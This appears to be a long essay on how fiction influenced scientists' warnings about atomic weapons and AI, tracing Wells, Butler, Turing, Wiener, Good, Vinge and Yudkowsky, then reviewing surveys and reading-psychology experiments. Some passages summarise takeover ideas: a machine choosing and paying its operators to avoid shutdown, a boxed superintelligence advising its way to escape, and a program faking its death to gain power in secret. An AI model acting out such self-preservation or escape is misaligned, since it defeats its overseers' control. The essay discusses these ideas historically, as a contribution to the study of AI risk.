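Szilard could not have got this mechanism from Wells, who wrote before physicists had discovered the neutron. He also did not know which element would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong.

In the spring of 1934, Szilard applied for a patent that described the laws of a chain reaction, including the idea of a critical mass. He assigned it to the British Admiralty because assigning it to the government was the only way to keep it secret. He explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". In January 1939 his friend Eugene Wigner told him that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. Szilard recalled that everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to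 me".

Szilard credits Wells with giving him a picture of the consequences of an atomic bomb before any experiment suggested that one was possible. By the summer of 1939, when Szilard drafted the letter about uranium that Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt, he had much better reasons for concern. In March he and Walter Zinn had found that uranium releases about two neutrons for every one it absorbs, and he expected a war with Germany, where Otto Hahn had discovered fission.

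Wells's novel probably made Szilard cautious earlier than he would otherwise have been, though he might have kept the patent secret without it. He was unusually quick to expect the worst. He moved his savings out of Germany after hearing one alarming speech in 1930, and in early 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin. He might well have worked out for himself that a sudden release of atomic energy would make a terrible weapon. But the physicists he approached in the months after his idea showed no enthusiasm even for the chain reaction.

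The Nuclear Museum goes further, saying that the novel "triggered a fascination with atomic energy". Szilard's own account doesn't support this, because he says he wasn't thinking about the book until the autumn of 1933. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports a different motive. In 1932 Otto Mandl, a timber merchant, told Szilard that humanity could save itself from endless wars only through some heroic enterprise, such as leaving the earth. Szilard replied that if he wanted to help with that, he would probably go into nuclear physics, since only atomic energy could carry people out of the solar system.

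Even this conversation has a connection to Wells, because Mandl owned the German rights to his books. It also took place in the year Szilard read *The World Set Free*, so the novel may have turned his mind towards atomic energy without his noticing. Szilard also misremembered a date, saying that Wells had placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, "the year in which it actually occurred". Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934, so this small mistake makes the novel look slightly more prophetic than it was.

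### Turing and Butler's machines

The idea that machines might replace us as the dominant beings on earth appeared in print long before computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and in 1863 sent a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. The letter is the earliest entry in the timeline of ideas about catastrophic risk from AI in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Butler wrote that machines were evolving, that over the ages we would become the inferior race, and that people should declare "war to the death" on them. He expanded the letter into "The Book of the Machines", part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would take over.

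Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, made in Manchester. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines ...", he said, in the way mentioned in Butler's novel.

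Turing gives reasons Butler did not have for expecting a fast takeover. His machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would learn. In a 1950 paper he had proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, a process he compared to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. Natural selection is slow because the less fit must die out first. An experimenter who can see what is wrong with a machine can choose a change that is likely to help, so machines might improve much faster than animals did.

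There is good evidence that Turing knew Butler's novel when he was young. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes his mother, who recalled that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens and wrote that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. This was a guess, published in 1959, after his death. Turing also listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, and Nicholas Furbank, one of his two closest friends, was Butler's biographer. If his mother was right, the novel made the young Turing want to build such a machine, much as HAL later inspired Pete Bonasso.

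Gonçalves also finds Butler's idea in Turing's 1948 report. Turing writes that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, but he does not mention Butler. This argument is weaker because it relies on the kind of resemblance that Quentin Skinner warned historians about. Anyone who accepts evolution can see that another species might one day overtake ours, and Turing makes that comparison himself.

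Turing also made his point without *Erewhon*, in another BBC talk first broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that thinking machines might be more intelligent than we are, and that even if we kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled. Pigs or rats could in theory humiliate us in the same way, he said, but the machines would probably arrive within the next thousand years, if they arrived at all. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes this talk as one of the earliest statements of the idea of artificial superintelligence.

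Turing may not have been warning anybody. Gonçalves thinks he sincerely believed the machines were possible, but reads his remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals, who prided themselves on their intelligence and feared for their jobs. Turing told his radio audience that this fear was probably mistaken, because intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. On this reading, he hoped the machines would spread power more widely. Butler was also a satirist, and Darwin's theory was one of his targets. A timeline that lists both men among the prophets of catastrophe therefore makes them sound more frightened than they probably were.

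### Wiener and wishes that come true

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used old tales of magic to warn people. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for two hundred pounds. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son, and offers them two hundred pounds in compensation.

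Wiener thought that automatic machines would be literal-minded in the same way, pursuing the goal people had given them even when it left out something any person would have taken for granted. He was thinking partly of machines that learn to play games, and of what might happen if a government used one to plan a war. If the programmers defined winning but forgot to specify that the country should survive, the machine might find a way to win that nobody would survive.

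Science fiction already had a version of this with machines. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots obey a rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". As Muehlhauser describes the story, they end up interfering in every human activity and lobotomising people who resist. Wiener's choice of Jacobs suggests that he wanted a tale that readers with no interest in robots would understand.

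The fable has almost exactly the same logic as Wiener's warning, so he may have first met the idea there. Or he may have just found it a good way to explain a problem he knew from engineering, where a control system does what its builder specified, even if the specification is bad. Either way, he had to add the reason it would happen in reality. The paw grants wishes cruelly because it is under a spell, while Wiener's machine could do harm without malice if it had an incomplete goal and enough power to carry it out before anyone could stop it.

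### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, gave the most influential argument about machines escaping human control, and he mentioned science fiction in the same paragraph. The argument, as set out by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
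2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design still better ones. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

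The third step is stronger than it may look. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve its own design. The fourth step needs an assumption that Good doesn't defend. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. But if each takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the first three will take seven years and the fourth another eight. Which case is more realistic depends on how hard it is to improve intelligence, and that doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

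Good spent more time on whether anyone would pay for such a machine. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. To estimate its value, he started from a calculation that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested a million times that amount, a "megakeynes". He admitted he was unsure whether this value would be positive or negative, since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant.

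After the fifth step, Good writes that it is curious how seldom people make this point outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In the next paragraph he mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. He gives no title, author or reference for the story.

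Good therefore treats the story as an objection he has to answer, and he had already answered it, without mentioning any story, in his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The essay also contains most of his 1965 argument. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at much greater expense one with that of a baby, and then for a little more money one with that of the baby Newton. They teach this last machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, and an "explosive development in science" follows.

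In a note to the word "explosive", Good cites publications of 1951 and 1959. The second, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, is a report on perceptrons, early machines that imitated networks of nerve cells. In it, Good (1959) says that a good enough machine could design an even better one, that an "explosion" would then occur, and that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He considered it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. This passage does not mention fiction either.

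In Good's writing, the argument came before the reference to science fiction, but that doesn't prove he thought of it without help. He drafted the 1965 paper by April 1963, only about a year after the essay on social implications, and he could have known the story for decades without thinking it worth mentioning in a technical report. His remark also implies that he had come across the point in science fiction. There were plenty of such stories by then, including John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which thinking machines outlive humanity.

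But Good could just as easily have got the idea from colleagues. In December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann told an audience at the University of Illinois that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Good's 1962 essay opens with Turing's 1950 paper, which lists Butler in its bibliography, so if Butler's satire did reach Good, it may have been through Turing.

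Good seems to have valued science fiction writers for considering possibilities other people ignored. This fits his approach to statistics as a Bayesian, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief and revised them as evidence came in. Gizmodo reports that he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, since no evidence could have changed his mind if he had started from zero. A person who reasons like this can seriously examine an idea from a magazine story without believing it.

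Good also invented scenes that would have suited a novel. In a 1970 paper quoted by Muehlhauser, he explains why being ready to switch off the power may not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In 1962 he had imagined the first two machines, one American and one Russian, meeting at a summit conference and deciding to merge. Four years later D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which an American and a Soviet supercomputer link up and take over the world. There is no evidence that either man influenced the other, and the Cold War would have suggested the idea to both.

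### The scientists behind HAL

Stanley Kubrick consulted I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, among other scientists, for *2001*. Arthur C. Clarke put both men in the novel he wrote alongside the film. In the novel, they make HAL possible by discovering in the 1980s how to grow artificial neural networks automatically.

This is a better trace than most because Clarke names both men and credits them with a discovery in a field they worked in. Good had called for artificial neural networks in his 1965 paper, and he had written about machines exterminating humanity nine years before the film was released, so the film cannot have given him the worry. His own contribution to the subject, the intelligence explosion, plays no part in the plot, since HAL never designs a better machine. Kubrick and Clarke invented HAL's turn against the crew.

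### Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge was a novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, so he could carry ideas between fiction and science himself. In March 1993 he told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls this event the Singularity, a point at which our models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

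Vinge credits others for much of this. He takes the word "singularity" from a conversation in which von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", though he thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. He takes the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good and quotes his whole definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Surprisingly for a novelist, he leaves out Good's advice to take science fiction seriously, which directly follows the quoted passage.

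Vinge thinks Good avoided the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thinks people could not safely lock it up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each of the masters' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years of thinking time. Over a period of years in the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to an escape.

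Nine of the thirty sources in Vinge's list are works of fiction, two of them his own. Most add very little to his argument. He cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music" for a picture of enormous changes happening within hours, and a Larry Niven story for a chilling portrait of a mind that lives too long without growing. Frank Herbert's *Dune* has a law against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". Vinge argues against such laws on the grounds that a country that bans a useful machine only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The same objection applies to the relinquishment that Bill Joy proposed seven years later.

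Asimov's Three Laws matter more, because Vinge treats them as a real proposal for keeping a superhuman machine safe. He rejects the proposal, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

Fiction influenced Vinge more through the experience of writing it. He says science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the concrete effects of the approaching Singularity, because their job was to work out in detail what technology might do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set stories about superhuman beings millions of years ahead, as Olaf Stapledon did, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

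The wall Vinge describes is weaker evidence than it sounds that superhuman intelligence was close. A writer cannot describe the thoughts of a mind far greater than his own, whether such a mind is ten years away or ten million. Vinge says he based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cites Hans Moravec. His struggles as a novelist may well have made him notice that superhuman intelligence would make the future unpredictable, but he could not have learned from them when it would arrive.

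It is hard to say whether the idea of the Singularity first appeared in fiction or nonfiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". But in his 1993 essay, he traces the spreading recognition of the coming upheaval partly to his own story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, a year after Good's paper. Broderick (2012), himself a science fiction writer, complains that people often deny Vinge proper credit by pointing to von Neumann's conversation or to Good, though Vinge himself shared the credit. Vinge's early readers included scientists such as Minsky, who wrote an afterword to his novella *True Names*. A man from Sun Microsystems, Joy's company, also discussed a draft of the 1993 essay with him.

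One of Vinge's younger readers was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. He recalls discovering the Singularity at sixteen in Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. He was struck by the commentary on "Bookworm, Run!" rather than the story itself. In it, Vinge explains that extrapolation breaks down once there are minds greater than ours. The idea did not frighten Yudkowsky at first, and he spent several years wanting to bring the Singularity about as quickly as possible. He later concluded that a superhuman machine would probably be deadly unless its makers first solved some very hard problems. He has since argued against treating fictional events as evidence.

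### Ideas and illustrations

Muehlhauser's timeline lists novels and technical papers side by side, and several ideas appear in a novel first. Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), for example, is about a program that spreads from computer to computer, improves its own intelligence and fakes its own death so that it can gain power in secret. Researchers later discussed this last idea as the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. The timeline is good evidence that Ryan had the idea early, but it does not show that any researcher got it from him. A researcher could arrive at the same idea by asking what a clever machine would do if people might switch it off.

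By this standard, Szilard and Yudkowsky most clearly took ideas from books by science fiction writers, and both say so. Szilard took a picture of atomic war that affected what he did with a patent. Yudkowsky took a claim about the limits of prediction, which he at first thought was good news. Vinge learned something from writing fiction, but he needed Good's argument and a hardware trend to turn it into a forecast. Turing's mention of *Erewhon* and most of Vinge's references to other novelists are illustrations, since the surrounding arguments work equally well without them. Wiener's fable is probably an illustration too, although its logic is so close to his own that he may have learned something from it. Good is the most uncertain case. The story of the machine that refused to design its successor added nothing he hadn't written in 1962, but he never said where he had first come across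 the idea of an intelligence explosion.

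## What interviews and counts show about technologists' reading

Szilard, Turing and Vinge left enough writing for others to trace how stories influenced their warnings. Most researchers don't, and a few famous cases can't show how common such influence is. Finding out requires asking ordinary researchers what they read or counting references to stories in their publications, which few people have done. *AI & SF?* (McCarty, 2022) asked an academic mailing list for good studies of how AI and science fiction are related. It mentioned only one that had gathered new evidence from researchers, and that study had itself noted the lack of empirical work.

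### Twenty AI researchers in Britain

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They describe the work as a pilot. From the interviews and evidence already published by others, they found that literature plays a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, the formation of a community, science communication, ethical thinking, and the modelling of possible futures.

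On research focus, the specialist whose team wanted a cooler interface after reading *Neuromancer* was talking about work already under way. Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing, which tries to make computers recognise and respond to emotions, said Agatha Christie's books had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Neither case concerns danger, and Christie did not write about computers.

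The best example of fiction influencing career choice is the researcher who wanted to be the real Susan Calvin, the expert in Asimov's stories whom people turn to when a robot behaves strangely. Having Calvin as a role model could have made the researcher more alert to danger, or it could have suggested that a good enough expert will always find the fault. Dillon does not say whether it had either effect.

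A major British AI research centre has two communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took the names as a sign that it was important to read both writers. If she then read Banks, her job led her to the novels rather than the novels leading her to the job. Anyone who surveyed only whether she read science fiction would count her among the people whom the genre might have drawn into AI. Dillon worries that such shared reading may also keep people out, since the interviews suggest that white Anglo-American men wrote most of the stories in circulation.

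Many interviewees talked about *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* or *Robot & Frank*, a film about an old man and his robot carer. They said such stories sometimes influenced them, but they also had to know the stories to talk to the public about science. Some used them as examples, and others used them as a starting point for explaining why the science is nothing like that. A researcher may therefore know *The Terminator* well mainly because audiences keep bringing it up.

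The last two areas come closest to beliefs about danger. Fiction helped some researchers think about the ethics of their work and its wider consequences. One said that the films of Andrei Tarkovsky, the Soviet director of *Solaris*, had helped with the question of minds in a way that philosophy had not, and another credited Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* with cultivating an ethical self-consciousness. Science fiction dominated when researchers discussed the societies their work might lead to. Dillon's examples, none of which is a story about a machine catastrophe, are Banks's Culture novels, Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars, and the life and writing of the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists, as a model for a world without work.

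The study is good evidence that fiction plays several different roles in researchers' lives. It provides very little evidence about fear, because Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard did not measure how dangerous their interviewees thought machines were, or whether any book had changed their minds about it. They also had no comparison group, such as chemists or AI researchers who never read novels. All the evidence of influence is self-reported, and people who like talking about books may have been more willing to take part. Dillon says that the six categories need testing by further research.

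Twenty interviews also can't show how common an experience is or rule out a rare one. If one AI researcher in twenty had become afraid of machines because of a story, more than a third of random samples of twenty would include no such person. The absence of such a person from Dillon's published examples is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Two researchers and an archive

Individual accounts of science fiction's influence are easy to find, but an article on the subject can give a skewed picture by quoting only the researchers who mention it. In *Meet the authors*, a published interview with the AI researchers Zhao, Lu and Zeng, Enmeng Lu says that science fiction films played an important role in shaping Lu's research career. Lu names *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and *Bicentennial Man*, which showed people and robots living together in harmony and made Lu eager to help bring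 that future about. Yuxuan Zhao, answering the same question, credits curiosity and the leader of their team, and does not mention fiction in the answer.

Lu's account is also about a career and hope. *A.I.* is an odd source of hope, since it includes a fairground where crowds cheer as people destroy unwanted robots. Lu may have remembered the robot boy's bond with his human mother and forgotten the fairground, much as Joy forgot Drexler's warnings.

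An archive can avoid some of these problems of memory. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, studied the reading of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who died in 2001. Wiscomb assembled about 37,000 documents from Simon's papers and compared his writing with about 450 books from his library. These documents are closer to the letters and diaries that would be the best evidence of influence, because Simon wrote many of them long before anyone asked him what had shaped his views.

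In Wiscomb's account, the books that mattered most to Simon were Greek and Roman tragedies, not science fiction. Simon loved and translated them, and Wiscomb reads his first book, *Administrative Behavior*, in light of them. Simon later carried that book's picture of a person into Logic Theorist, his early AI program. He also discussed free will with the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. Wiscomb argues that this literary training profoundly shaped Simon's scientific work, a strong claim to base on resemblances between texts. The dissertation is about how Simon thought, not about fear of machines. But it is a reason to ask technologists about more than science fiction, since narrower questions would miss a stronger influence such as Sophocles.

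### Counting mentions in research papers

Counting references to science fiction in published papers does not rely on anyone's memory. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched the main proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers. They searched the full text of 5,812 papers for six spellings of "science fiction" and found at least one in 83 papers, the earliest from 1982. Those 83 papers contained 175 mentions, and 51 of them had only one each.

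The team then read the 83 papers and discarded 31 as irrelevant, including a study of how adults search the internet in which a participant merely said they knew where to find science fiction books for children. The remaining 52 papers were fewer than one in a hundred of all those searched. Of these, 21 named a particular work or author, and the rest referred to the genre in general.

Most of the examples concern design. One paper recommends science fiction films as a source of gestures for controlling computers, because film-makers have to invent gestures that an audience understands at once. Others describe companion robots as science fiction that is now becoming real. A 2009 paper on conflict between people and computer agents takes its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut and discusses Asimov's law of obedience, but researchers could study disobedient machines without ever having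 been frightened by HAL.

The count could understate or overstate influence. It would miss a paper that mentioned HAL without using the words "science fiction". Researchers may also leave out a novel that gave them an idea, because it looks frivolous in a list of references. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes a survey of 194 employees that supports this suspicion. Many of them did not see science fiction as a legitimate source of ideas under their workplace's norms. But many mentions are probably decorative, which would make the count too high. One of the three highest counts, nine mentions, comes from a 1992 panel discussion whose speakers included the novelists Bruce Sterling and Vernor Vinge, so science fiction was almost certain to come up.

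Of the 83 papers, 33 date from 2015 to 2017, so mentions have become more frequent. But these are raw counts, which tend to rise when a conference accepts more papers.

A later count is more relevant to the question of danger. According to Pintér, Omar Mubin and colleagues searched the computing literature in 2019 for eighteen popular robots from science fiction and found 121 mentions in 102 papers. The robots appeared more often in philosophical papers than in technical ones, and dystopian elements were more common than utopian ones. But a philosopher might mention the Terminator to argue that it is a misleading picture of AI, and that paper would add to the total just as a warning would. Both counts measure what researchers write about, which may differ from what they believe.

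### Surveys that do ask about fear

Several surveys have asked the general public both what they watch and what they fear. Pintér summarises a 2015 survey by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee of a representative sample of 1,541 Americans, which found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The relationship was moderate and remained after controlling for demographic differences such as age. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who consumed more science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose them than viewers of *Star Trek*.

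Research on technologists lacks comparisons like these. But the comparisons don't show whether the viewing or the alarm came first, since people who already find robots alarming may enjoy films about alarming robots. The results are also less consistent than they look. In a third American survey, Paul Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among fans who often discussed technology with people they knew.

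If news makes that much difference to the general public, researchers who build the technology could differ even more. Pintér's review comes closest to a survey of technologists' fears with a study by Ardra P. Kumar and S. Rukmini of 128 engineering students, who watched films, read an article about how people and robots interact, and answered questions. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, and about half expected growing social anxiety from living alongside superintelligent machines.

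Kumar and Rukmini's study doesn't show where these future engineers got their beliefs. As Pintér points out, it doesn't report what the students thought beforehand or whether science fiction fans differed from the others. Half of them might have given the same answer without seeing a film.

Some experts also use science fiction as a label for ideas they find implausible. In the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, almost all the participants said that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, belonged more to fiction than to reality. Most thought that AI was narrow and far from superintelligence. The participants included scholars in the humanities and social sciences, so not all of these views came from people who build AI. The interviews can't show whether films had led any of them to dismiss the idea.

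### What goes with concern among AI experts

A more direct way to explain worry is to compare worried experts with unworried ones. Field (2025) did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) His sample was 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and only about a tenth replied.

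Field found that the experts' answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

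The two groups also differed in how well they knew AI safety research. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew this term fairly well or better, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

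Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know this research. That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. Some of the correlations are also weak. The one between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The safety researchers were much more worried than everyone else, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

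None of the questions that Field describes is about fiction, so his survey can't show whether worried experts read more of it. But when he asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Field thinks that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *The Terminator*, may have crowded out the technical arguments even among experts. If so, fiction has made some experts less worried, but he did not test this.

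Field also gave each participant one of four short readings at random: Bill Joy's essay of 2000; a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell; part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which tells a vivid story about the near future; or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Still, his results don't suggest that a few pages of Joy or Aschenbrenner's scenario easily frighten experts.

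### How much a history of reading could tell us

None of this research compares what worried and unworried technologists read when they were young. In an invented example of such a comparison, 300 of 1,000 AI researchers are worried about dangerous machines, and 80% of them read science fiction when they were young, compared with 75% of the other 700.

| Invented figures | Read science fiction when young | Did not | Total |
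|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not worried | 525 | 175 | 700 |
| Total | 765 | 235 | 1,000 |

Of the 765 readers, 240 (about 31%) are worried. Before learning anything about a researcher's childhood, we would have put the chance that he or she was worried at 30%. Learning that the researcher had Asimov's books as a child raises that chance by about one percentage point.

The change is small because a worried researcher is only slightly more likely to have read it than an unworried one, in the ratio 80 to 75. Learning that someone did not read it is a little more informative, because non-readers are rarer. Of the 235 non-readers, 60 (about 26%) are worried.

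If the 765 readers had worried at the same rate as the non-readers, about 195 of them would have been worried instead of 240. Even if reading explained the whole difference, it would account for a net increase of only about 45 worried people, and 255 of the 300 would still need another explanation. Because 45 is a net figure, some stories might have frightened 100 people while others reassured 55.

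A gap this small is also hard to detect. If reading and worry were unrelated, a survey of 1,000 people would still produce a gap of this size about one time in twelve. A researcher would need roughly 2,700 answers to have a good chance of detecting it, which at Field's response rate means emailing about 27,000 people. Twenty interviews could not detect it, though they are much better for finding out what a survey should ask.

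### A study that could answer the question

Such a survey would first need a definition of worry. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It would be clearer to ask how likely a particular event is, such as AI systems permanently taking control from people by 2100. The survey should also include separate questions about what people can imagine and what they expect, as Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students did.

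Interviewers should ask about danger before they ask about books. In Young and Carpenter's survey, the link between science fiction and opposition to autonomous weapons was stronger among people who had first been thinking about science fiction. Asking only whether someone read science fiction is too vague. Interviewers should also ask which books the person read and at what age, since someone may have read Banks only after joining a laboratory with a room named after him.

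Finding people whom science fiction hasn't reached would be much harder. Of the 60 students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed, 45 said they didn't like the genre, yet many students used films such as *The Terminator* to describe a terrible future. People who have never seen the films encounter such images through memes and ordinary conversation. A comparison of readers and non-readers would therefore compare people who had absorbed a great deal of science fiction with people who had absorbed somewhat less. The difference in worry between them would probably understate the genre's effect.

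Even a very large survey of AI researchers would miss people whom science fiction had put off the field, such as a boy who lost interest in computers at thirteen because of *The Terminator*. If there are many people like him, the readers who went into AI may seem calmer than science fiction readers in general, because the stories either attracted them or left them unmoved. To include the people who were put off, researchers would have to start with several thousand schoolchildren of about twelve. They would record what the children read, how likely they think various dangers are, and whether they already like taking things apart, since that could lead to both the reading and the later worry. They would then ask again every few years until some of the children were working on AI.

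If the future engineers who read frightening stories became more worried soon afterwards, and similar children who read other books did not, that would be good evidence of influence. If the worry appeared only at twenty-five, after they had started building the systems, that would suggest that the work caused it. The follow-up should also ask for their reasons each time. An engineer who says at twenty-five that machines might resist being switched off could have got the idea from HAL or from a recent laboratory test, and may no longer remember which by forty.

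## How a story can change what a reader believes

Psychologists have run many experiments in which they give people a story and question them afterward, which is much quicker than following schoolchildren into adulthood. Most of the volunteers were students, and most of the stories had nothing to do with machines. The experiments are still useful because they separate the steps by which a novel or film could raise someone's estimate of a danger.

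### Getting lost in a story

Readers usually argue with an essay they disagree with, but Green and Brock (2000) proposed in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* that readers mostly don't argue with a story that absorbs them. Green and Brock call this absorption "transportation", a state in which the reader's attention, feelings and mental pictures all go to the events of the story, and facts that contradict the story become harder to bring to mind.

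In one experiment, 97 undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Students who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common than less absorbed students did. They scored 11.35, against 10.26, on an index built from two questions with eight possible answers each. The difference is about one step on one question.

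In a separate check on 50 students, beliefs measured five to nine weeks before the reading did not predict how absorbed the students would be. This is some evidence against the explanation that people who already feared shopping centres found the story more gripping. Absorption might matter because absorbed readers notice less that seems false. In another experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, and the others circled more than ten.

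To show that absorption changes beliefs, the researchers had to vary how absorbed readers were, and they failed twice. Some students told to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader got caught up in the murder story and forgot to look. The same task did reduce absorption in a fourth experiment, in which 258 students took part and the story was milder. It was about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to harm each other. On a seven-point scale, students who read it normally averaged 4.86 for agreement with its implied beliefs about loyalty and friendship. Those who looked for hard words averaged 4.65, and a comparison group who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50.

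The story changed beliefs, and probably changed them more when people read it properly. But the two kinds of reader differed by only 0.21 points, and once adjusted for how well they had understood the story, the difference was no longer clearly larger than chance would produce.

Green and Brock also told some students that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. In the third experiment, they told a further group that the murder was a doctor's dream. These labels made no consistent difference to what the students believed afterwards. About a third of the students in the third experiment later got the label wrong, so they may have ignored it. In the fourth, students had to confirm before reading whether the story was fact or fiction, and it still changed their beliefs about as much when it was labelled fiction as when it was labelled fact.

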